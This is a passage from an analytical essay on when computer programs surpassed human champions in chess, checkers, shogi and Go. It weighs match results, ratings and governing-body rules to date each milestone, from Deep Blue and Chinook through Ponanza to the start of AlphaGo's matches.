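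After Hsu left IBM in 1999, he tried to arrange a match with Kasparov himself. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes a talk that October in which he sought private money for a chess card that would fit in an ordinary PC. He hoped to play in 2001 or 2002 and thought his chances were better than even, but he had not yet started work on the card. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a Malaysian chess column, summarizes an open letter Hsu published a few months later. After spending what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip, Hsu wrote to Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, to ask whether Kasparov was serious and would put his title at stake. Williams ruled out a title match at once, which Hsu did not mind because he believed that only humans should hold the title. After a long email exchange, Williams wrote that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in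 any way", and Hsu gave up.

Quah reports that Hsu concluded Kasparov had effectively backed down from his own challenge. This is a little harsh, because the column relies on Hsu's side of the correspondence, and Hsu acknowledged that he might have offended Kasparov in his dealings with Williams. The match Kasparov turned down also differed from the one he had demanded and been refused. IBM was no longer involved, and the opponent would have been a machine that did not exist yet.

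Kasparov's opinion of the 1997 match changed over the next two decades. A 2005 forum post listed on the Chessprogramming wiki quotes him as saying in an interview that IBM had "committed a crime against science". By December 2016, after reviewing the games for his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he had softened, saying in a podcast that he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team and now thought less of the chess on both sides, including his own.

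The refusal of a rematch does not change the result of the 1997 match. Deep Blue won 3½–2½ under rules that both sides had accepted, and FIDE's regulations do not give a beaten champion an automatic second match. The refusal does limit what anyone can infer about strength. In 1996 Kasparov lost a game to an unfamiliar opponent, studied it and then won the match comfortably. A rematch would have tested whether he could do the same against the 1997 machine, but without one the only evidence is the six games of that match.

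IBM's refusal is weak evidence that it expected to lose, because the company already had its publicity and so had reason to stop whether its machine was stronger or weaker than Kasparov. Kasparov's refusal of Hsu's offer is likewise weak evidence that he expected to lose. A forecaster who had required a rematch to confirm the win would have had no event to judge.

### The Fredkin Prize

The body awarding the Fredkin Prize had to decide whether a computer had beaten the world champion. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, had established the $100,000 prize for computer chess at Carnegie Mellon in 1980. Deep Thought won an intermediate prize. *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess* (Berliner, 1991) sets out the conditions in three pages of the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. Hans Berliner worked at Carnegie Mellon on Hitech, a chess machine that competed with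 Hsu's, so the team that eventually won the prize had to meet conditions written by a former rival.

The conference programme of the American association of AI researchers (AAAI, 1997) lists the prize presentation for 29 July 1997 in Rhode Island. Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joseph Hoane split the money. GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again* reports that Kasparov declined to attend. Hsu remembered the AI researchers giving the team a standing ovation, whereas in New York part of the audience had booed the team after one of the games.

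Published accounts disagree about what the Deep Blue team's $100,000 prize was for. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* describes it as an award for the first time a computer beat a world chess champion. GameSpot refers to "a chess Grandmaster" instead of a world champion. Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* describes the challenge as beating the best human player in the world, and Hsu's lecture biography describes it as defeating the world champion in a regulation match.

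These wordings would have led to different payments. A prize for beating a grandmaster would have gone to Deep Thought by 1990. A prize for beating a world champion, with no mention of a match, would arguably have been due on 10 February 1996. Since the $100,000 was still unclaimed after that date, the administrators must have required a match, as the lecture biography states. They also accepted Kasparov as world champion although FIDE recognized Karpov. If Fredkin had asked for a machine that was better than the best human player, the administrators would have had to settle a question that Schaeffer and Plaat had just answered with "not yet".

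## Chess after Deep Blue and the dates that ratings give

### What six games can show

Deep Blue scored 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1 in its six games against Kasparov in 1997, an average of 0.583 points a game. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

edge = 400 × log₁₀(0.583/0.417) ≈ 58 points

This is the best single estimate of Deep Blue's edge from the score alone. Its margin of error depends on how much the results varied from game to game.

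1. Subtract the average from each result, square the six differences and add them up. The total is 0.708.
2. Divide by 5 (one less than the number of games) and take the square root. The answer, 0.376, is the standard deviation, a measure of how far single results tend to fall from the average.
3. Divide that by the square root of 6. The answer, 0.154, is the standard error, a measure of how far a six-game average tends to fall from the true one.
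4. Go 1.96 standard errors down and up from 0.583. The range runs from 0.28 to 0.88, and ranges calculated in this way should contain the true average about 95 per cent of the time.

Deep Blue may have been anywhere from roughly 160 Elo points weaker than Kasparov to roughly 350 points stronger. At the upper end of that range, Kasparov was lucky to score 2½ in the match.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, n. Deep Blue's average exceeded one half by 0.083, which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level once it is larger than 1.96 × 0.376/√n. That takes about 78 games, or thirteen matches like the one in New York. Even then, a machine whose true average was 0.583 would score below that average, and so miss the threshold, about half the time. A four-in-five chance of a significant result would have required about 160 games.

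These figures are crude because the standard deviation comes from only six results. The usual correction for such a small sample replaces 1.96 with 2.57, which widens the range to about −250 to +660. The method also assumes that the games were independent and the players did not change, but IBM could alter its program overnight, and Kasparov said that losing game 2 affected his later play.

Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, also called six games "far too few to decide something so important". He had organized the 1996 match, and he judged that man and machine were essentially equal in 1997.

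### The matches of 2002 to 2006

Deep Blue never competed again after the match, but other programs met leading players at slow time controls over the next decade.

| Year | Human | Machine | Human's results, game by game | Score (human–machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | ½ 1 1 ½ 0 0 ½ ½ | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 1 ½ 0 ½ ½ ½ | 3–3 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 0 ½ 0 0 0 0 | ½–5½ |
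| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | ½ 0 ½ ½ ½ 0 | 2–4 |

Kasparov also played Deep Fritz in 2003, and Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, include the games in their collection.

Kramnik was the only reigning champion of the three men. He had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, though Kasparov stayed at the top of the rating list. Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* mentions two matches after 1997 between a computer and a world champion, both tied. These are presumably the first two in the table. If so, the museum wrote the page before Kramnik's defeat in 2006 and counted Kasparov as champion three years after he had lost the title. FIDE's report of that defeat, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006), gives Kramnik the title without qualification. Someone who had bet on a computer beating "the FIDE champion" in a match could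 therefore have collected in December 2006, without the argument that the split title would have caused in 1997.

Kramnik led Fritz 3–1 halfway through their 2002 match in Bahrain. According to ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002), he won games 2 and 3 in simplified positions, but after two rest days Fritz's team had prepared it to keep the queens on the board, and he took only one point from the last four games. ChessBase makes Fritz, so it was reporting on its own product. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the team could change only the program's preferences among its stored openings during the match. Kramnik blundered in game 5. In game 6 he resigned a position that turned out the next day to be defensible, as Kasparov had done in 1997.

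In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik recalls that during his preparation he went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the choice depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement. Kramnik concluded that Kasparov had been much the stronger player in 1997 and had lost his nerve. His comparison draws on more evidence than the match score, because it uses every move rather than just six results. But it measures Deep Blue against Fritz rather than against Kasparov, and Kramnik described it from memory some 17 years later.

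Kasparov's 2003 match with Deep Junior finished level at 3:3 after he and the program's human team agreed to a draw in the last game. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that Kasparov had a slight edge in that game, gave up material for the initiative and then offered a draw. The team refused, but agreed two moves later.

The rules for that match took months to negotiate, and ChessBase published them only days before the first game. They addressed most of Kasparov's complaints from 1997. The rules for Kramnik's second match, which ChessPro's *Kramnik* reproduces, went further in some respects.

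| | 1997, Deep Blue | 2003, Deep Junior | 2006, Deep Fritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the arbiter | the ACM, subject to both sides' agreement | FIDE, subject to both sides' agreement | the match organizer |
| What the champion could study beforehand | no recent games | a copy of the program from its latest official event, or from six months before the match if that was more recent | the final match version, eight weeks before |
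| Who received the machine's logs | no clause | the arbiter and a rules committee, in confidence | the arbiter and Kramnik's team |
| Changes between games | any | any | short additions to the stored openings, new preferences among them, and bug fixes |
| Changes during a game | any, on the machine's own time | repairs that restored the earlier state | repairs, or an approved substitute machine |

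The 2003 rules would have done much to settle the argument over game 2 in 1997. Besides the log, Deep Junior's operator had to give the arbiter a copy of the program, so that officials could set up a disputed position and see whether it chose the same move. The machine had to run at the venue without any connection to the internet or another computer. However, Kasparov could not see the logs himself. The team could also change anything between games, so he still did not face one fixed opponent.

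In 2006, Kramnik obtained a nearly fixed opponent and concessions that no human rival would have made. While Deep Fritz was playing stored opening moves, he could see its options and preferences on his own screen, and he could adjourn a long game until the next day. The conflict of interest remained, however. *The Last Man*, a web article on the match, says that ChessBase orchestrated it.

Adams, ranked seventh in the world with a rating of 2741, had much less help against Hydra, a machine with 32 processors and special hardware. He told Arghandewal in *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'* (2005) that he had signed the contract a month before the match and had only 20 published Hydra games to study, compared with about 2,000 of his own. He thought better preparation might have earned him one point instead of half a point.

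Hydra's score of 5½ out of 6 against Adams corresponds to a rating advantage of 417 points, and adding that to Adams's rating gives about 3160. In ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the statistician Jeff Sonas warns against such figures because 55 out of 60 would give the same number but be far more impressive. His own method accounts for match length and gives performance ratings of about 2850 for Hydra and 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997.

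Six games were still enough to show that Hydra was stronger than Adams as he played in London. If the two had been equal, Hydra would have scored 5½ or more less than 2 per cent of the time, whatever the share of draws. Neither match with Kramnik produced as clear a result, so the statistically strongest win of the period was against a player who was not world champion.

Deep Fritz's 4–2 win in 2006 corresponds to an edge of 120 rating points, with a rough 95 per cent range from −30 to +335, so it does not clear the threshold either. One of its two winning games came from a freak mistake. ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) describes how Kramnik overlooked a mate in one move in a drawn position. He needed to win the last game to level the match, and he chose a defence he did not normally rely on.

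The Washington Times (2006) nonetheless said that Deep Fritz had simply outplayed him in that last game, and that even near-perfect play had earned him only draws. The results support this view. Over the 2005 and 2006 matches, the machines won seven games, drew five and lost none. If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of the machines winning all seven decisive games would have been 1 in 128. The total combines two machines and two men, but it is good evidence that the best programs had by then overtaken the best players.

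### Testing the 2006 date

AI Impacts arrives at 2006 by a different method, using the first time a program's rating (Rybka 1.2, at 2902) exceeded the highest human rating (Kasparov's 2851). But a second AI Impacts page, about whether chess programs improved smoothly, says that the 1997 match "marked the point at which chess AI became superhuman". That page does not argue for the 1997 date, so the rating comparison is the one worth testing.

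Rybka's rating is hard to compare with human ratings because Rybka earned it against other programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association runs thousands of games between programs on standard computers, so it measures the differences between them well. The association had to compare its programs with human players to place the list on the human scale, and it repeatedly found the programs overrated. The Chessprogramming wiki lists reductions in nearly every year from 1985 to 1989, the largest about 70 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, because the top of the list was too high compared with humans.

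Rybka's margin over Kasparov was 51 points, about half the size of that last correction. In AI Impacts' figures, the top rating on the list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, about 47 points a year. At that pace, the crossing would move to about 2007 if the list were 100 points too high, and to about 2003 if it were 100 points too low.

The computer list may be wrong in its spacing as well as its level. If a small improvement lets one program beat another very regularly but makes less difference against people, the gap between the two programs will be wider on the computer list than it would be on the human list. There is a hint of this in the correction made in 2000, which was needed, according to the wiki, because the top of the list was too high. If the spacing is wrong, subtracting 100 points from every program corrects the top but leaves the lower part of the list too low, and the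 top drifts upward again as programs improve.

The date also depends on hardware. The association tested programs on ordinary computers, whereas Deep Fritz had eight processors in Bahrain and Hydra had 32. A date from the Swedish list therefore applies to a program that somebody could run at home, and the strongest machine in the world may have reached the same level earlier. When the association moved some programs to faster computers in 2008, the average rating on the list rose by 120 points, more than twice Rybka's margin in 2006.

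Kasparov's rating of 2851 is also an awkward benchmark. He had retired in 2005, so a program that passed his record could not play him.

Still, 2006 is a reasonable date. The match results independently support the same period, with programs level with the two best players in 2002 and 2003 and clearly ahead in 2005 and 2006. In their chapter titles, Müller and Schaeffer put machine strength at 2750 for 1996–1997, 2850 for 1998–2003 and "3000+" from 2004. A range of 2003 to 2007 fits the evidence better than any single year, and it leaves Deep Blue's standing in 1997 unsettled.

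That is a date for when machines became stronger than the champion. Kramnik gives a later date for when people could no longer hope to win. He thought beating a top program was still possible in 2006, though difficult, but that humans had no chance by around 2010.

### Why the matches stopped

During the 2006 match, Kramnik said in an interview that if he won, it would probably be the last human victory over a computer, Chess Daily News reported. After losing, he told reporters he would like a rematch in a year or two (BBC News, *Chess champion loses to computer*, 2006). His 2018 foreword mentions only the two matches with Deep Fritz.

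Like IBM in 1997, the makers of the winning machines had little left to prove by playing again, and Adams did not expect a second match with Hydra for that reason. Players had less and less reason to accept matches, although the money was good. Kramnik received $500,000 even though he lost. Nigel Short, then the British number two, described the Adams match as a business proposition in which a grandmaster takes $10,000 to be humiliated on a London stage for six days. Most of the grandmasters ChessBase knew had stopped following the games because they found them painful.

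Shahade (2006), in *Fritz Wins Match 4:2*, suggested that longer matches or slower games might make the contest more even. Slower games could well have helped, since people blunder less when they are not hurried. Longer matches probably would not have, because they reduce the role of luck, which favors the stronger side, and by 2006 that was the machine. They also give a person more time to tire. A longer match would help only a player who could find a weakness in the program and return to it, as Kasparov did in 1996, and who could stop the program's team from fixing it between games.

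Interest moved to contests between programs. Newborn had planned a book about the three matches against Kramnik and Kasparov in 2002, 2003 and 2006, but found as he worked that the question had become which program was best. Sixteen chapters of the finished book cover events played only between machines.

Now that these matches have ended, the size of the gap is hard to measure. At the 676-point gap in AI Impacts' ratings for 2020, a person would draw about four games in a hundred and lose the rest. Luck could easily change the four draws to two or six, which correspond to gaps of about 800 and 600 points, so a hundred-game match would be a poor check on the figure. Programs have not become weaker since 2020, so the gap is still several hundred points, but games on equal terms cannot measure it much more precisely.

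A handicap that brings the score close to even makes each game far more informative, because either side might win. David Levy, who had drawn up the rules for Kasparov's 2003 match, proposed in 2005 that the machine start without one of its pawns. He thought the best human players would still win on those terms, and that organizers could make the match more even by speeding up the games. As programs improved, organizers would slow the games down again and eventually take away a second pawn.

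## Checkers and shogi, where governing bodies decided who could play

Chess programs had no official way to reach a world champion, so their makers arranged matches privately. In checkers (draughts), a program qualified for a title match in 1990 through an ordinary tournament, and the federations that controlled the title then barred computers from title matches. In shogi, or Japanese chess, the professionals' association stopped its members from playing programs in public without permission. The dates when programs beat the champions in checkers and shogi therefore depend partly on what these bodies allowed.

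### How Chinook earned a title match

In 1962, a checkers program by IBM researcher Arthur Samuel beat Robert Nealey. IBM claimed the win as a success, and its *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion. But Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, according to a book by Jonathan Schaeffer quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020).

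Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on a much stronger program, Chinook, in 1989. The American Checker Federation let it enter the 1990 U.S. National Open, a biennial tournament that determined the world champion's challenger. The champion, Marion Tinsley, won the tournament. Chinook came second without losing a game and drew all four of its games with him. Second place earned it a 40-game match for the title (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992, *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program*). Chinook was the first program to earn the right to play for a human world championship.

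Tinsley lost only seven of the thousands of checkers games he played in the last 45 years of his life, according to Schaeffer's obituary, *Marion Tinsley* (1996). Most people played for a draw against him, and he had grown bored with them. He enjoyed playing Chinook because it took risks. In an exhibition match in December 1990, he beat it with one win and 13 draws.

The American federation and the English Draughts Association refused to sanction the title match because they did not want a computer playing for a human title. A sport can reasonably reserve its championship for people, but the federations did so only after one of them had admitted Chinook to the qualifying tournament.

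Tinsley could not change the federations' minds, so in 1991 or 1992 (Schaeffer's accounts differ) he resigned his title and signed a contract to play Chinook anyway. This embarrassed the federations, since any new champion would hold the title only because Tinsley had given it up. They quickly created a separate Man-Machine World Championship, between the best human and the best computer, and named Tinsley "World Champion Emeritus". Derek Oldbury took over the ordinary title.

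Tinsley was therefore no longer the official world champion when he played Chinook in August 1992. The University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship* still calls him the World Checkers Champion, and Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues (1993) describe the match as the first in which a program played for a human world championship. In the obituary, Schaeffer concedes that the match was not the "official" championship, but regards Tinsley as the champion and Chinook as his official challenger.

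### The matches of 1992 and 1994

The first match took place in London over 13 days, and the players had an hour to make 20 moves. Tinsley won the fifth game, and Chinook won the eighth and later took a 2–1 lead. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reports that Chinook's team then resigned a game, which levelled the score at 2–2. Tinsley won the 25th and 39th games and took the match 4–2, with 33 draws.

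The game that Chinook's team resigned was presumably the one it later described as a forfeit in a drawn position. Without the forfeit, Tinsley would have won 3–2. Chinook was also somewhat lucky. After the match, the team found errors in its endgame databases, which are tables that give the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play. These errors could have made Chinook lose the first game.

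A 4–2 score is weak evidence that Tinsley was the stronger player. If the two had been equal, he would have won at least four of the six decisive games about a third of the time. His 20½ points from 39 games correspond to an edge of only 18 rating points by the Elo formula.

For the rematch, Chinook ran on a computer with twice as many processors, each five times faster, and had a library of openings 12 times as large. Its team also tried to mislead Tinsley. In 1992 the team had replaced the part of the program that evaluates positions, so that the published games he had studied came from a different version. Before the 1994 match it altered the program's style slightly. It also hid the new library during that summer's tournaments by making Chinook pause on moves it could have played at once. Tinsley said before the match that he had worked out the program's weaknesses, but he had prepared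 for an earlier version, as Kasparov did three years later.

The match began in Boston on 15 August 1994, and the first six games were draws. Only the second gave either side a real chance of winning. Tinsley made an early mistake in that game but found the one move that saved him. A minute before the seventh game, he said that he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. Hospital tests found nothing alarming, but on 18 August he resigned the match and the title, citing his health. The organizers tried to persuade him to postpone the match instead, but failed. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week.

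### Whether Chinook beat the champion

Under the rules, Chinook became the man-machine champion. Anyone who had bet on a computer winning that title could have collected, but a bet on a computer beating Tinsley would have been harder to settle. Schaeffer writes that Chinook "reluctantly" became champion by forfeit and that Tinsley remained undefeated over the board.

Tinsley's resignation counts as a loss, but it is evidence only about his health. Kasparov's premature resignation in 1997 also counts as a loss, and it is at least some evidence about the play, because he gave up over the position Deep Blue had reached against him.

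Under the rules, Tinsley's withdrawal in 1994 and the Chinook team's forfeit of a drawn game in London in 1992 both count in deciding who held the title, but neither is useful for judging strength. Never falling ill could be considered a real advantage for a program, since stamina is arguably part of match play, but programs have failures of their own. Anyone who counts the withdrawal for Chinook should therefore also count the forfeit for Tinsley. If the forfeited game counts as a draw and the withdrawal is left out, Tinsley won three games over the two matches, Chinook won two, and 40 were draws.

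The six draws in Boston are weak evidence that Chinook had improved. At the 1992 rate of 33 draws in 39 games, six in a row would happen more than a third of the time. Chinook's results against other opponents are better evidence. It lost 7 of its 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only one of 196 in 1994 and 1995, 44 of them against other programs. These results show that it was much stronger than before, but not that it was stronger than Tinsley. Tinsley hoped to regain his title in a rematch in the summer of 1995, but he died that April.

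A less famous match better fits the description "computer beats world champion". In April 1994 Chinook played Oldbury, the official world champion, and won three games, lost none and drew nine. Both sides agreed to keep the score and games secret until after the Boston match, although Tinsley learned that Chinook had won. Anyone who requires a match win over the holder of the human title would therefore date the event to April 1994, four months earlier than usual. However, the match was an exhibition, and Oldbury was champion only because Tinsley had resigned. Few people in checkers would have accepted a win over Oldbury as a win over the best player.

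After Tinsley withdrew, the organizers flew in Don Lafferty, whom Chinook's team considered the second-strongest human player, to challenge for the man-machine title. He and Chinook won one game each and drew 18, so Chinook kept the title. Chinook lost its game because somebody had written "and" instead of "or" in one of its rules while repairing a different fault. In a rematch in Petal, Mississippi, in January 1995, Chinook won one game and drew the other 31. In the game it won, it used an opening move that its team had added to the library two days before the match.

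Both federations recognized Chinook's title after that match. Chinook had now won a title match over the board, but by a single game. It won two, lost one and drew 67 of its 70 match games against Lafferty, counting an earlier exhibition match of 18 draws.

Chinook's lead was clearer in the ratings. It was first on an American Checker Federation list from the mid-1990s with 2712, ahead of Ron King with 2632 and Lafferty with 2625. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 87 rating points over Lafferty should have given Chinook a score of about 20 from the 32 games in Petal, but it scored 16½. A player can gain a high rating by often beating weaker opponents and still draw nearly every game against the best ones.

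### The 1994 date and the 2007 proof

AI Impacts dates superhuman checkers to 1994, citing the six draws and the official win in Boston. But it concludes from them only that Chinook "appears to have been close to as good as the best player", which is a weaker claim than superhuman. It takes its data mostly from Wikipedia, warns that the accounts there disagree, and does not mention the Oldbury match.

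1994 makes more sense given the page's method of using direct success against human players instead of ratings. For chess, AI Impacts used ratings, which gave 2006 rather than 1997. A forecaster who compares the two games in AI Impacts' data is therefore comparing dates based on different definitions.

The mid-1990s are still a reasonable estimate. Chinook almost never lost a game, and after Tinsley's death no human player had a comparable record. The ratings and the 1995 match support 1995 at least as well as 1994.

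Schaeffer told Sports Illustrated in 1992 that checkers was solvable, meaning that perfect play could be worked out. His team kept enlarging its databases to do this. They covered about 40 billion positions in 1992, 148 billion in 1994, and later 440 billion, which was every position with eight pieces or fewer. At the 1994 U.S. Championship, officials used a database to settle a game that Tinsley was trying to win against Elbert Lowder. The database showed that the position was a draw.

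In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw from the standard starting position. This made checkers "weakly solved", meaning that there is a known method for securing the best possible result from the start, whatever the opponent does. A program that follows the proof will never lose from that position. This is much stronger evidence than a match, because it also covers opponents the program has never played.

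The proof does not show when programs overtook people, because a program can be better than every human without being perfect. It also has little bearing on Tinsley in 1994. If he had played a game perfectly, the best result any machine could have achieved was a draw. No program can meet a definition of superhuman checkers that requires winning regularly against any human, however well that person plays.

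Weakly solving a game does not require knowing the best move in every position. AI Impacts notes that a program could still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes. Chinook's team had worked on this in the 1990s by teaching the program to prefer drawn positions in which a person might go wrong. In all three games it won against Oldbury, Chinook had announced a draw before he made his mistakes.

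The championships of the 1990s also differed from the game in the proof because players drew one of 144 openings by lot, which fixed the first three moves. A program that relied only on the proof might have to start from a position the proof didn't cover.

### Shogi and the need for permission

Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Programs took so long to become strong because of this rule, according to Matsubara's (2015) statement for the Information Processing Society of Japan, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言*. They reached strong amateur level only in the 2000s. Professional shogi has several major titles, with Meijin and Ryūō among the most important, so it can have more than one reigning champion at a time.

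In a lecture in January 2018, the shogi professional Kazuki Kimura recalled that he and Akira Watanabe, who then held the Ryūō title, each played a program in July 2005 after giving up a bishop as a handicap (Kimura, 2018, *人工知能について思うこと*). Watanabe won and Kimura lost. That September, a program called TACOS played a professional without a handicap and had the better position until late in the game, but lost.

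The Japan Shogi Association then forbade professionals to play programs in public without its permission, a rule TechWave (2010) dates to October 2005. Kimura gives two reasons. If professionals kept accepting such games, one of them would eventually lose, and the press coverage could damage the profession's reputation. The association's president, Kunio Yonenaga, also wanted any contest between people and programs to be a large event with a sponsor.

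Programs played strong amateurs instead. In May 2008 they won both games against two leading amateurs, with 15 minutes a side. In November, with an hour a side, they won one game and lost one. Takizawa (2019), in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5)*, finds only two important games against professionals between 2006 and 2010. He thinks programs had reached the level of an average professional by 2010, and regrets that they did not play the best professionals more often in those years. Because of the rule, there is very little direct evidence from the period when programs were catching up with professionals.

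The Information Processing Society had set up a project to beat a top professional and wanted games to begin in the 2009 financial year. It struggled to find sponsors during the recession and did not deliver its formal challenge until April 2010. It claimed its program was a match for the Meijin. The association replied that it admired the society's nerve, and chose Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading woman professional, as the first opponent.

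### The sponsored matches

The main public games without a handicap were as follows.

| Date | Human side | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Akira Watanabe, Ryūō | Bonanza | Watanabe won |
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, holder of a women's title | Akara 2010 | Program won |
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired | Bonkras | Program won |
| March–April 2013 | Five professionals | Five programs | Programs won three, lost one, drew one |
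| April–May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, winner of a tournament to choose the professionals' representative | Ponanza | Program won 2–0 |
| April–May 2017 | Amahiko Satō, Meijin | Ponanza | Program won 2–0 |

Watanabe's game was close until the program made a mistake near the end. Kimura remembers how tense Watanabe looked, and believes fear of being the first to lose made players too cautious. Against Shimizu, the society used a system that combined the outputs of four programs, including Bonanza, to choose each move.

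Yonenaga played the 2012 game himself. He had studied Bonkras for many hours and opened with a king move that players rarely make, to steer the program away from the recorded games it had learned from. Fujitsu (2012), whose laboratory produced Bonkras, called its win a "decisive victory". Kimura could not judge the program's strength from the game, because Yonenaga was long retired and had played so strangely.

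The next year Shinichi Satō lost to Ponanza, and The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013) reported this as the first public defeat of an active professional. Shimizu was also active when she lost in 2010, but women professionals have a separate system of ranks and titles, and the newspaper evidently did not count them. Kimura's loss in 2005 was in a handicap game. Satō's loss was therefore the first only among games played on equal terms against players in the main professional ranks.

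The Japan Times reported in *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013) that Hiroyuki Miura, a top-ranked player since 2001, lost the last of the five games that spring. Not all of the human team were leading players. Some professionals did not want to take part, including Kimura, who thought preparing would interfere with his ordinary tournaments. In 2014 he heard the researcher Hiroyuki Iida claim that programs could beat professionals even after giving up a rook. Kimura thought this was absurd, but later accepted that programs had overtaken people sooner than he had realized.

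By 2016 the conditions were much stricter. The rules of the match series, Denōsen (2016), gave each side eight hours per game over two days and required a professional from the association to referee. Ponanza's developers had to use the version from an earlier tournament between programs and could improve it only during a fixed period.

For the 2017 match the organizers chose five hours a side, because they thought three hours too short for a person and six too tiring. Satō was able to borrow Ponanza beforehand. JapanesePod101's *Showdown Between AI and Shogi Master*, a language lesson and so a weak source, says he played more than 150 practice games and won hardly any. If that is right, the practice games are better evidence of Ponanza's superiority than the two-game match, which a player equal to Satō would win 2–0 about a quarter of the time. Satō said after the match that the program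 was beyond the level of present-day players.

The same lesson calls the 2017 match the first between a program and a titleholder, but Watanabe was Ryūō when he played Bonanza ten years earlier. The 2017 match was the first in which a program beat a reigning Meijin, though the loss did not affect Satō's title.

Kimura did not expect any professional to challenge a program again. The strongest opponents for programs are now other programs, as in chess. Hiru News' *AI programmes dashing hopes of second-move shogi players* reports that the side that moved first won 83.9 per cent of the time in the final league of the world computer championship in May 2026. Some people there worried that programs might eventually find a way for the first player to win every game, though nobody has proved that such a strategy exists.

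### 2015 or 2017

The Information Processing Society ended the project without waiting for a match with the Meijin. In the society's journal for November 2015, Matsubara declared that the project had in effect achieved its goal. He wrote that an analysis showed programs had caught up with the top professionals by February 2015, meaning that a program would probably win more games than it lost over a long series. He acknowledged with regret that no top professional had played a program since the project began.

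This claim is about strength, so it can be true without a match. To hold a match, professionals needed the association's permission and organizers needed money. A date based on the first match against a Meijin therefore also depends on when the association and a sponsor agreed to hold one. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)* (October 2015) likewise rates the best programs as equal to the best people. Takizawa's 2019 paper in the same series rates the programs as stronger.

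The society's statement has two weaknesses. Matsubara chaired the committee that ran the project, so he was judging his own committee's success. The analysis he cites to support the February 2015 date appeared six months earlier, in August 2014. Either it was a projection or he cited the wrong article, and in both cases the month is less certain than it looks.

The case for 2017 is that anyone can check the result. A reigning Meijin practised against the program, then played it in two slow games and lost both. Two games alone would not prove much, but Kimura says that Ponanza had won every game it played in the series since 2013, at least five in a row. An equal opponent would lose five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, though this figure is rough because the program kept improving and faced different people.

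The 2017 result shows that programs had caught up with the best players by then, but it cannot confirm the 2015 date, because Ponanza had had two more years to improve. The mid-2010s is a good estimate of when programs caught up, but if the criterion is a win over a reigning Meijin, the date is 2017.

Even the 2017 match would not clearly have met the society's original goal. A footnote to the 2015 statement defines a top professional as someone who has held several titles, such as Meijin and Ryūō, for several years or more. Satō won his first title, Meijin, only in May 2016, from Yoshiharu Habu, who still held three others. In 1996 Habu had predicted that a computer would beat him in 2015. Matsubara's 2015 statement confirmed that no program had yet played a top professional under the project, so the match Habu predicted had not happened, although he may have been about right about when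 programs would be strong enough to beat him.

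## AlphaGo and the question of who was Go's champion

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Go has no single world championship like FIDE's title match in chess. It has several international tournaments, and reporters often call the winner of any of them a world champion. By February 2016, the South Korean players Lee Chang-ho and Lee Sedol had won 21 and 18 international titles, respectively. Anyone recording when a computer beat "the world Go champion" therefore has to specify a person, a title or a ranking list.

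There are four possible dates, all within two years, for when AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the world champion at Go. None of the contests had an official title at stake.

| Date | Human side | Standing at the time | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui | European champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol | Winner of 18 international titles | Won 4–1 |
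| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | Professionals playing online | Varied | Won all 60 games |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie | First in the world rankings | Won 3–0 |

### Fan Hui, a champion with a low ranking

Fan played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London headquarters. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published a paper on how the program worked. Someone who checked on New Year's Day 2016 whether a program had beaten a Go professional in 2015 would have wrongly concluded that none had.

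Before AlphaGo, no program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap, the extra stones that the weaker side places before play begins. Programs had beaten top professionals only with a handicap of four or five stones.

Fan had won the European championship three years running, so a computer had beaten a Go champion, but the strongest professionals come from China, South Korea and Japan. Fan was ranked 2 dan on a professional scale that goes up to 9, and one list placed him 633rd in the world. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the Chinook checkers project, compared AlphaGo to a "child prodigy" that lacked experience. He said the real achievement would come when it played somebody from "the true top echelon", and he expected Lee Sedol to beat it.

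### Lee Sedol, five games in Seoul

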